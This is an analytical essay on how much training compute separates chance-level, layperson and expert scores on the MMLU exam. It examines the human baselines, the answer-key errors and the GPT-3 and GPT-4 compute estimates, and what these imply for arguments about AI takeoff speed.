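# How much training compute separates chance, average and expert scores on MMLU-style exams

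## The exam, the compute scale and the question

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model described in 2020, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam called Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). GPT-4, announced in March 2023, answered 86.4% correctly. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates usually put it at somewhat under 100 times the amount used for GPT-3.

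The two scores cover most of the range between a layperson and an expert. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU. Non-specialists hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, scored 34.5%, and the exam's designers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based partly on exam statistics and partly on guesswork. GPT-3 scored about nine points above the crowdworkers, and GPT-4 about three points below the expert estimate. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that ordinary and expert performance are a short distance apart in training compute, and weaker still as grounds for forecasting that AI systems will cross other ranges of ability just as fast.

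### The exam

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced an exam designed to test what a model had learned from general text rather than from a large bank of practice questions. The exam covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra and virology to professional law and world religions, and some subjects appear at more than one level (high school, college, professional). Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Of the 15,908 questions, 14,079 are in the test set, with at least 100 in every subject. Most of the others form a validation set for adjusting a model's settings, and five per subject serve as worked examples.

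Every question has four options. One of the college biology questions runs roughly as follows. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a fully recessive gene variant. If the population is in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium (mating is random and gene frequencies are stable), what share of people carry the variant but should not expect to develop the cancer? The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. A person with the cancer has two copies of the variant, so the variant's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 1/20. Carriers have one copy, so their share is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. Some questions are easier, such as an elementary mathematics question in which the test-taker has to see that 30 players in teams of five make six teams.

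The tester gives the model a prompt that announces multiple-choice questions on the subject, shows up to five examples with answers, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D without having to write out any reasoning, and the tester takes the most likely letter as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers over the whole test, so subjects with more questions count for more.

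Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without the worked examples, some six points lower than with them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also gives GPT-4's score with five examples, so a difference in prompting does not explain the gap between the two headline scores. The average over 57 subjects also hides large differences between subjects. GPT-3 got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and it did better in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics, although people learn elementary mathematics first.

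Because guessing alone earns 25%, raw scores flatter a weak test-taker. The usual remedy is to rescale them so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect paper gives 1:

chance-corrected score = (score − 25) / 75

GPT-3's corrected score is (43.9 − 25) / 75, or about 0.25. A student who knew the answers to a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would, on average, get about 44%, close to GPT-3's raw score. GPT-4's corrected score is about 0.82, more than triple GPT-3's, although its raw score is only roughly double. *Included benchmarks*, the documentation for a capabilities index from the AI research institute Epoch AI, applies the same correction to multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.

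The correction is a slightly crude convention. Test-takers can often rule out two of the four options and then guess correctly half the time, so a corrected score of 0.25 does not literally mean that GPT-3 knew a quarter of the material. The correction also does not change the compute gap between two human levels. It stretches the scale evenly, so models pass the crowdworkers' raw and corrected scores with the same amount of compute.

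### Measuring training compute

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, defines a floating-point operation as a computer adding or multiplying two numbers (*Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024). Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works. A cluster that sustains 10^15 FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3,640 such days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

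Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For most language models a short rule comes close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model reads. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP above.

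The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention typically takes less than 10% of the total compute for the models they list. The error can be larger for models that do not use all their parameters on every token, such as "mixture of experts" models. For these, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, counts only the active parameters. With that change, the rule is still commonly used. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses it for its own training runs.

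The rule can't be applied to GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. Epoch AI instead estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. This is about 67 times GPT-3's figure, which the opening comparison described as "somewhat under 100 times".

Ratios like this are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs). The number of OOMs between two amounts is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so a factor of 10 is one OOM, a factor of 100 is two, and a factor of 67 is about 1.8.

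Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each factor of ten takes up the same width. Part of the reason is practical. On an ordinary axis with GPT-4 a metre from zero, GPT-3 would sit a centimetre and a half from zero, and the smallest model in the GPT-3 family about a hundredth of a millimetre. But there is also a regularity in the data that makes factors of ten the natural steps. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, a number that expresses how badly a model predicts the next token. With model size and data chosen well for the budget, the loss fell as a power law:

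loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Under this law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, for small and large models alike. The relation held over about eight orders of magnitude. OpenAI later fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, adding a constant for the loss that no amount of compute removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code.

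Exam scores improve less smoothly with scale than loss does. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, the largest with 13 billion parameters, all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give. Only the full-sized model scored clearly above chance, although scores on other tests had improved more steadily from one size to the next.

Compute alone does not determine the score. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model with additional training on question-answering datasets other than MMLU. It scored 48.9%, five points more than GPT-3. Brown and colleagues estimate that the main training run of the 11-billion-parameter T5 used 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-3's compute. (They use a multiplier of 3 instead of 6 because only half of T5's parameters are used for any one token.)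 So even in 2020, a different way of training could matter more on this exam than a tenfold difference in compute, and the difference in compute between any two scores depends on which models are compared.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other writers measure from an earlier point. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive work to when it could automate all of it, because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the approach to human level. His longer *Takeoff speeds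 report* also separates growth in AI's abilities from growth in its effects, since regulation might delay the use of very capable systems for decades. He argues that the speed matters because a fast takeoff leaves less time to react to early signs of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also makes it more likely that one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

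Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cover, so its duration is roughly the distance divided by the average speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which counts better methods as additional computation. In the simplest version of his calculation, the distance is 4 orders of magnitude, developers cover about half an order of magnitude a year, and takeoff lasts eight years. If the distance were half as long, takeoff would last four years at the same speed. In its 2026 model update, the AI Futures Project still set one of its forecast milestones, the full automation of coding, by the effective compute it would require.

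Nobody can measure how much compute separates two levels of ability until models have reached both. MMLU is attractive because models have already covered such a range, with human scores near both ends, and their training compute is known at least roughly. If less than 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute separate a mediocre human score from an expert one, the whole range of human ability may be narrow, and AI may pass through it quickly.

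That argument relies heavily on one exam, and the same figure can support the opposite conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's review of the report, notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 are roughly 2 OOMs apart, and that the improvement between them may well be smaller than the improvement from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them. On that reasoning, 2 OOMs is closer to a minimum for the takeoff distance than to an estimate of it.

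### A test that models have outgrown

MMLU is no longer useful for comparing the best models. It was the dominant general test through 2023, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), and then saturated as leading models consistently scored above 90%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level observed. By its index, 29 of the 60 language-model tests it examined show high or very high saturation. The definition doesn't require models to match human experts, and a test can still distinguish between models long after they have surpassed those experts.

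Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the best MMLU score at each date and found that it levels off at about 94%, only about four points above the estimate for experts. The curve is based on seven data points and fits only slightly better than a straight line, so the 94% is a rough estimate of the ceiling. By August 2026 the developers of the leading models had stopped reporting MMLU scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no MMLU result for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, while Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters on each token, had a reported 90.6%.

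A model well behind the leaders thus scores above the expert score estimated in 2020. AI can clearly reach expert level on this exam. The remaining questions are how much compute that took and what, if anything, that amount implies about abilities that no multiple-choice exam covers.

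## What the human reference scores measure

An estimate of how much compute separates laypeople from experts can't be more reliable than the two human scores it depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues devote one sentence to the lower score, the crowdworkers' 34.5%, and only a few to the upper one, the experts' 89.8%. MMLU has no figure for the level in between, an ordinary candidate who has studied for the exam.

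### The crowdworkers' 34.5%

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Mechanical Turk workers only as "unspecialized". They do not state how many people took part, how many questions each answered, what the workers earned, how long they had or whether they could look things up. They also do not mention any check that the workers were paying attention.

Corrected for guessing, 34.5% becomes (34.5 − 25) / 75, or about 0.13. Someone who knew the answer to about one question in eight and guessed the rest would get the same score on average. That is low for an exam that includes elementary arithmetic and high-school geography as well as virology. The workers may not have known the material, or they may have rushed, since Mechanical Turk pays by the task and a careless answer can earn as much as a careful one. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

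A later experiment suggests that haste, or something like it, contributed to the Mechanical Turk workers' low scores. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, which required scores from non-specialists working alone. The researchers hired five people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, at no less than $20 an hour, to answer 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions without web search or any other help. Four of the five averaged 57.2%, a chance-corrected score of 0.43, which is more than three times that of the Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers paid nothing extra for correct answers, but they report that everyone made a serious effort and sent them pages of comments.

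The fifth participant scored 84%. Bowman and colleagues excluded this score because their experiment required people who knew less than the model. They could not entirely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the participant suggested an unusual talent for trivia. The exclusion was reasonable for a study of supervision, but it removes the participant whose score is most informative about the range of human ability. Including the fifth participant raises the average to nearly 63%.

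Five people and 100 questions make a small study. The luck of the draw in the questions could shift one person's score by five points or so in either direction, though this falls far short of explaining a gap of 23 points between two groups of non-specialists. Differences in the material may explain a little more. In pilot runs Bowman and colleagues came across recurring formatting errors, and MMLU's maintainers fixed the most systematic of them in August 2022, two years after the Mechanical Turk test. (Bowman and colleagues believed that nobody had put MMLU questions to human participants before them, so the 34.5% had evidently escaped their notice.)

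Inattention could easily account for the rest. If 70% of the Mechanical Turk answers had been random clicks and the other 30% as good as those of Bowman's four participants, the average would have been about 34.7%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility makes the Mechanical Turk average weak evidence of what laypeople know.

The choice between the two groups matters for the compute distance because GPT-3's score of 43.9% falls between theirs, nine points above the Mechanical Turk workers and 13 points below Bowman's participants. If the Mechanical Turk workers represent the layperson, GPT-3 had already overtaken the layperson in 2020, but with Bowman's participants as the reference, a later model marks the lower end of the distance.

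Whether a layperson may use a search engine matters at least as much. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most of their questions came from PDFs or websites that print the questions and answers on separate pages. A patient worker with a browser could therefore find many of the answers, and the score would then measure persistence. No one has reported such a score for MMLU, although non-specialists with web access were tested on GPQA, a later set of graduate-level science questions. Bowman and colleagues measured a related kind of help by letting the same four people consult a chat assistant. The assistant alone scored 57.2%, the same as the people alone. Together they averaged 75.4% on a second set of 100 questions.

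It is unclear whether the fairer comparison for a language model is a person with a browser or one without. The model can't look anything up during the exam, which favors comparing it with a person who can't either. But it has already read a large part of the web, possibly including pages that discuss the topics in the questions, and a layperson without a browser has had no such preparation. We can't tell which condition the 34.5% score reflects, because nobody outside the original team knows whether the workers were allowed to look things up.

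### The experts' 89.8%

To estimate the upper figure, 89.8%, Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores on the exams behind MMLU's questions. This is the share of correct answers for a candidate who does better than 95% of those who sit the exam. Where they couldn't find that score, they made "an educated guess". They report only one of the component scores, about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, whose questions make up the subject "professional medicine". Since this is below the overall estimate, the other subjects must average slightly more than 89.8%.

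"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" does not state how many of its 57 subjects have expert scores based on guesses. There may be many, because some subjects don't correspond to an obvious exam. "Moral scenarios" takes its questions from a research dataset about everyday moral judgments, and "miscellaneous" includes pop culture. Other questions come from university courses or were written for readers of Oxford University Press books, and nobody publishes percentiles for those.

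Even with complete statistics, the 95th percentile would mean different things in different subjects. On the medical licensing exam, it marks the top 5% of people who have spent years in medical school. The high-school psychology questions resemble those on the Advanced Placement exam, where it marks the top 5% of the teenagers who take it. "Expert" here means a top candidate at the stage of education the exam is meant for. A working specialist who sat the exam decades ago might do better or worse than that candidate.

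Bowman and colleagues accurately describe the 89.8% score on MMLU as the hypothesised performance of a committee of experts, with a different specialist for each subject. No person or group has ever achieved this score. In their table of results, however, they list it as 90.0% in the same column as the measured scores, under the label "published estimates", so a reader who goes straight to the table could easily take it for a test result.

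A single expert would probably score far below a committee of experts. A physician at the 95th percentile gets about 87% on professional medicine, but medical training doesn't help with many of the other subjects. One professional law question, for example, is about whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up towards a hermit's house and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The answer options differ over what the hermit intended and what he reasonably feared. Suppose the physician scores 90% in ten subjects close to medicine and does as well as Bowman's four participants in the other 47. With all subjects weighted equally, the physician would average 63%, only six points above a layperson and 27 below the committee.

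So most individual experts would probably score much closer to the layperson than to the "expert level". Hendrycks and colleagues suspected as much when they observed that GPT-3 had broader knowledge than people but, unlike people, who master several subjects, had mastered none. Comparing a model with the "expert level" still makes sense if the practical alternative to the model is a team of specialists. But that level is misleading as a measure of how much individual people differ, which is what arguments about a narrow human range usually concern.

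If Bowman's excluded participant scored 84% honestly, one well-read generalist came within six points of the committee, a gap smaller than the margin of error of about seven points on a 100-question sample. MMLU scores may then depend more on wide reading than the term "expert" suggests.

### The missing average

MMLU has no score for the average human that people often refer to in arguments about AI progress. Its crowdworker score comes from people who had not studied for the exam, and its expert score is an estimate for the top of each field. Several exams modelled on MMLU, or on the same idea, do however include results from real candidates.

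The largest of these is *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a Korean exam compiled from 533 sources, mostly licensing tests, along with the civil service aptitude test and the college entrance exam. Son and colleagues found human results for about 90% of the exams, with an average of 62.6% correct. Most of the licensing tests require 80% to pass, so the average candidate fails. The passing score on the civil service test averaged 83.7% over five years. Son and colleagues therefore treat 80% as the minimum for a human expert and assume that the best experts score close to 100%.

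Nearly all of these average candidates are specialists by the standards of the Mechanical Turk test. About 70% of the 243,777 questions that Son and colleagues kept after filtering come from exams that require at least two years of work experience, and some exams require at least nine. The candidates' 62.6% also can't be compared directly with model scores. Son and colleagues built the test set from the questions with the lowest human accuracy, so candidates would presumably do worse on it than on the exams as a whole. They also advise against a direct comparison because the exams attract such different groups of people.

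Turkish high-school students do much worse. *TurkishMMLU* (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) draws about 10,000 questions from an online platform where the education ministry helps students prepare for the university entrance exam. For each question, the platform shows what percentage of users' answers were correct. For the middle 40% of questions by difficulty, it is between 28% and 41%. The questions have five options, so guessing earns 20%, and the chance-corrected scores run from 0.10 to 0.26. On a four-option exam like MMLU, the equivalent raw scores would be about 33% to 45%, roughly the range from the Mechanical Turk workers to GPT-3.

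The Turkish students' scores may understate what they know, because they come from practice tests that have no consequences for the student. A student may take a test before studying the topic, to find out what to study, or may click through it to reach the video solutions that the platform offers afterwards. The scores are therefore weak evidence that these students know no more about their own curriculum than crowdworkers know about MMLU. Yüksel and colleagues also do not report how many students answered each question.

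The third set of results comes from large official exams. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) draws 20 tasks from exams such as the Chinese college entrance exam (12 million candidates a year), the American SAT (1.7 million) and the LSAT for law schools (170,000). Across the tasks, it puts average human performance at 67 and top performance, usually meaning the best 1% of candidates, at 91.

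The closeness of the 91 to MMLU's 89.8% means little, because many of these numbers are not percentages of correct answers. For the SAT, the LSAT and the Chinese entrance exam, Zhong and colleagues took the official scores of a median and a top candidate and rescaled them so that full marks equal 100. SAT totals run from 400 to 1,600, so on a scale where 1,600 equals 100, the lowest possible score would be 25. The figures also describe whole exams, while the benchmark contains only the questions that a computer can mark. All three LSAT sections are given the same median and top scores, 56 and 91. The SAT's 66 and 94 are even listed for a version of the reading test with the passages removed, which no candidate has ever sat. For three other datasets, the human figures come from earlier papers and may not describe exam candidates.

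| Group | Score | Chance-corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students on practice questions of middling difficulty | 28–41% | 0.10–0.26 | Yüksel and colleagues |
| Mechanical Turk workers on MMLU | 34.5% | 0.13 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Four paid non-specialists on 100 MMLU questions | 57.2% | 0.43 | Bowman and colleagues |
| Average candidates in Korean exams | 62.6% | 0.50 | Son and colleagues |
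| Average human performance on 20 exam tasks | 67 | cannot be calculated | Zhong and colleagues |
| Usual pass mark of Korean licensing tests | 80% | 0.73 | Son and colleagues |
| Expert estimate for MMLU | 89.8% | 0.86 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Top human performance on 20 exam tasks | 91 | cannot be calculated | Zhong and colleagues |

An average test-taker would score somewhere in the 60s on MMLU, about midway between GPT-3 and GPT-4, if the results from real exam days carried over. If the Turkish practice results carried over instead, GPT-3 would match or beat the average test-taker. The evidence doesn't show where in this wide range the average test-taker's score lies.

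None of these figures transfers reliably to another exam, because designers set an exam's difficulty with their own candidates in mind. In AGIEval, the average human score runs from 40 on competition mathematics to 88 on the Chinese version of a civil service logic test, and the gap between average and top scores runs from 50 points in the mathematics to eight in the logic. Such differences depend partly on who takes the exam and partly on how many easy questions it contains. GPT-4's standing relative to people also varies by exam. It scored about 60% on both the Korean exam and AGIEval, slightly below the human averages, but its 86.4% on MMLU is within a few points of the expert estimate. Language accounts for some of this difference, since the Korean exam and more than half of AGIEval's tasks are not in English.

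The average test-taker's score also depends on when they are tested. A student who will score 65% on an exam might still get half of the practice questions wrong a week before it. Two years after the exam, the same student may have forgotten most of the material and would count as a non-specialist in a study like Bowman's. Exam statistics measure people at or near their best, in the one subject they have just prepared for. Nobody prepares for 57 exams at once, so a true average for MMLU would have to be another composite, drawn from 57 different groups of candidates.

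### Errors in the answer key

Every MMLU score, human or machine, also depends on whether the official answers are right. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject, against the original sources where they could find them. They found errors in more than 9%. Sampling every subject equally overrepresents the subjects with the most errors, so the estimate for the full exam is lower, at 6.49%.

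Some questions are unclear or refer to missing material, such as an econometrics question that asks the reader to "consider again" an equation 16 that isn't included. Others have garbled options. In college chemistry, the software that copied the questions sometimes turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped option D. Some questions have no correct option, some have several, and some have the wrong letter in the answer key. In formal logic, one formula counts as correct while the same formula without its redundant brackets counts as wrong. In virology, one wrong answer in the key is that sending the American army to West Africa prevents Ebola outbreaks. Virology is the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong key in about a third of them.

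Even a test-taker who knew everything would lose marks on faulty questions. If they lost the mark on every one, the highest attainable score would be about 93.5%. If they got a quarter of them right by luck, it would be about 95%. Both figures are close to 94%, where Krakauer's curve of the best model scores levels off. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, since a badly worded question often still has a recognisable answer. The error rate is also uncertain. When three annotators checked the same questions in five error-prone subjects, they agreed almost perfectly about formal logic but noticeably less about virology and human sexuality.

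The ceiling may differ for people and models. Models did worse on the faulty questions in most of the error-prone subjects, but in professional law and formal logic Gema and colleagues found some cases where models did as well or better on them. They suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers from their training data, which would let a model score higher than a human expert could through knowledge alone.

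The expert reference score seems too high because of the errors in MMLU, and a lower target would take less compute to reach. The 87% for medicine comes from candidates who sat the real licensing exam, with its real answer key. MMLU's copy contains mistakes that those candidates never faced. If experts score 89.8% on the sound questions and get between none and a quarter of the faulty ones right, they would score about 84% to 86% on MMLU as it stands. GPT-4's 86.4% would then be at or slightly above expert level instead of three points below it. This calculation is rough because it treats the guessed components of the expert score as exam results and assumes that the errors fall evenly on easy and hard questions.

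The corrected expert score and the higher score for attentive laypeople make the human range on MMLU look narrower. It shrinks from 55 points (34.5% to 89.8%) to about 28 (Bowman's 57.2% to about 85%).

### Problems common to human baselines

MMLU's reference scores were collected no less carefully than is usual in the field. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores for two older, popular benchmarks: SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best systems had outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, but Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because the conditions lowered human scores and helped the machines.

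On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a sample of the questions given to the systems. In one case the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, but the researchers did not disclose it for one task. On that task, where each answer was either right or wrong, people made errors 18.2% of the time, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay was one reason. For six tasks, the organisers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a trial round, so the "human performance" scores on those tasks describe the better half of the applicants.

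They also object that some baselines average the scores of individuals while others let several people vote on each answer. In Bowman's data, the four participants averaged 57.2% on MMLU individually. When the researchers combined the same answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the human score rose to 66.0%.

Small changes in the test conditions can have even larger effects. An earlier study of simple text puzzles had reported human accuracy of about 90%. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated the test and found a similar result when people could look back at the statement while answering. Accuracy fell to 73% when the question appeared only after the statement had gone. GPT-4 scored 81%, which is higher than people who couldn't reread the statement but lower than those who could.

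Declerck and colleagues' criticism applies well to the crowdworkers' 34.5%, because the workers' pay and conditions are unknown and probably made people look worse than they are. It does not apply to the 89.8%, which involved no participants. That figure is more likely to overstate human performance, since it is based on an imaginary committee that never misreads a question.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, would have prevented most of the confusion. It asks developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the test the model took. Those without a human baseline should explain why and, if they rely on expert judgment instead,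 describe how they obtained it. Bowman's small study meets most of these requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues report only where they recruited people for the 34.5% score and that those people lacked specialist training, and they give only the general method and one of its inputs for the 89.8%.

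## Training compute of the models at each level

Training compute is easier to determine than the human scores. The main exception is GPT-4, at the upper end of the range, whose compute outsiders know only from leaks and second-hand reports.

### GPT-3

GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP can be calculated from its published size and amount of training data. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, so compute within the family rises roughly in proportion to model size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, and 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP for the second largest, with 13 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, used nearly 14 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, and the family has no model between them.

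Researchers can also estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. GPT-3's training run reportedly used 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days. A V100 can perform at most 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the cluster could have done at most 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The actual training compute was about 20% of this maximum, a utilisation rate below the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs. Even if the reported chip count and duration are accurate, assuming a typical rate would have given an estimate of 4.8 to 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the true figure.

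All these figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Including those experiments can reverse a comparison. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, counting experiments.

### GPT-4

Most of what outsiders know about GPT-4's training comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter. Patel and Wong (2023) described the model in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published four months after its release, using information gathered "from many sources". They wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up from GPT-3 by a factor of 100. The paywalled details soon leaked, and the technology news site The Decoder summarised them.

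A year later, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on roughly 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. They give the cluster's peak speed as 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Running at that speed for 95 days would give 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so their estimate implies about 42% utilisation, well inside Epoch AI's typical range. The total would have been 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation for 90 days, and 2.7 × 10^25 at 50% for 100 days. At the 20% OpenAI achieved with GPT-3, it would have been about 1.0 × 10^25. Other accounts mention 25,000 chips, which would reach Patel and Nishball's total at about 34% utilisation.

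The leaked design allows a count from size and data as well. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each. Each token passes through only two of the experts, plus some 55 billion parameters that all tokens share, so about 277 billion parameters are active at a time. With 13 trillion training tokens, the usual rule gives

6 × (2.77 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

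Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters instead would give 1.4 × 10^26, more than six times as much.

The two calculations agree almost exactly, but both use inputs from SemiAnalysis, and the published total may itself have been derived from the model's size and token count. Their agreement therefore shows only that the account is internally consistent. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 also relies on second-hand reports, so it may not be independent either.

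In its guide to estimation, Epoch AI uses GPT-4's training compute as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category with a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that would put GPT-4 between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.3 to 3.3 OOMs above GPT-3, a range so wide that the comparison with GPT-3 would be nearly useless.

But the interval describes a whole category of estimates, and its extremes are implausible for GPT-4. At the bottom of the range, the reported cluster would have finished training in about three days. The top of the range would have required far more hardware than anyone had by March 2023, when GPT-4 was already trained. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, the largest data centre in December 2025, could complete around 70 runs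 of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A run 31 times as large would have used over 40% of that site for the same period. A factor of two either way seems a fairer allowance. It covers the plausible utilisation rates and a moderate error in the number of chips, but not the possibility that the leaks were wrong altogether.

### Compute and scores side by side

Few of the leading models released after GPT-4 are useful for relating compute to exam scores. When a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark results, including MMLU. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. Although these estimates are off by only a factor of 2.2 on average, using them here would be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of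 how benchmark scores depend on compute. This excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, among others.

The models in the table below don't have this problem. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the training compute of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. The figures for Llama 2 and Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are calculated from their published sizes and token counts using the usual rule. The GPT-3 scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other scores come from the models' developers. The three smaller GPT-3 models have two compute figures each because their sizes are disputed.

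| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Test conditions | Source of compute; source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 "Ada" | 6.4 × 10^20 or 4.8 × 10^21 | 25.9% | up to five examples | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3 "Babbage" | 2.4 × 10^21 or 1.2 × 10^22 | 24.9% | up to five examples | same |
| GPT-3 "Curie" | 1.2 × 10^22 or 2.3 × 10^22 | 26.0% | up to five examples | same |
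| GPT-3 (full size, "Davinci") | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% | up to five examples | same |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% | five examples | Wei and colleagues; DeepMind |
| Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10^23 | 67.6% | five examples | Wei and colleagues; DeepMind |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | five examples | size and data; Meta |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 69.3% | five examples | Wei and colleagues; Google |
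| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 70.0% | five examples | none; OpenAI |
| Kimi K2 (base model) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 87.8% | five examples | size and data; Moonshot AI |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86.4% | five examples | Epoch AI; OpenAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% | five examples, after instruction tuning | Epoch AI; Meta |

Scores rise with compute overall, but very unevenly. Gopher used only 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3 and scored 16 points higher, which is over a third of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Chinchilla then scored almost eight points higher than Gopher with about the same compute. DeepMind had given it a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained it on more than four times as much text. (The usual rule gives Chinchilla 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of an OOM above the figure Wei and colleagues list.) PaLM used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla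 and scored less than two points higher.

Kimi K2 outscored GPT-4 with about a seventh of the training compute, only about one OOM more than GPT-3 used. The compute needed for a given score has fallen over time, so the number of OOMs between two scores depends on when developers trained the models being compared.

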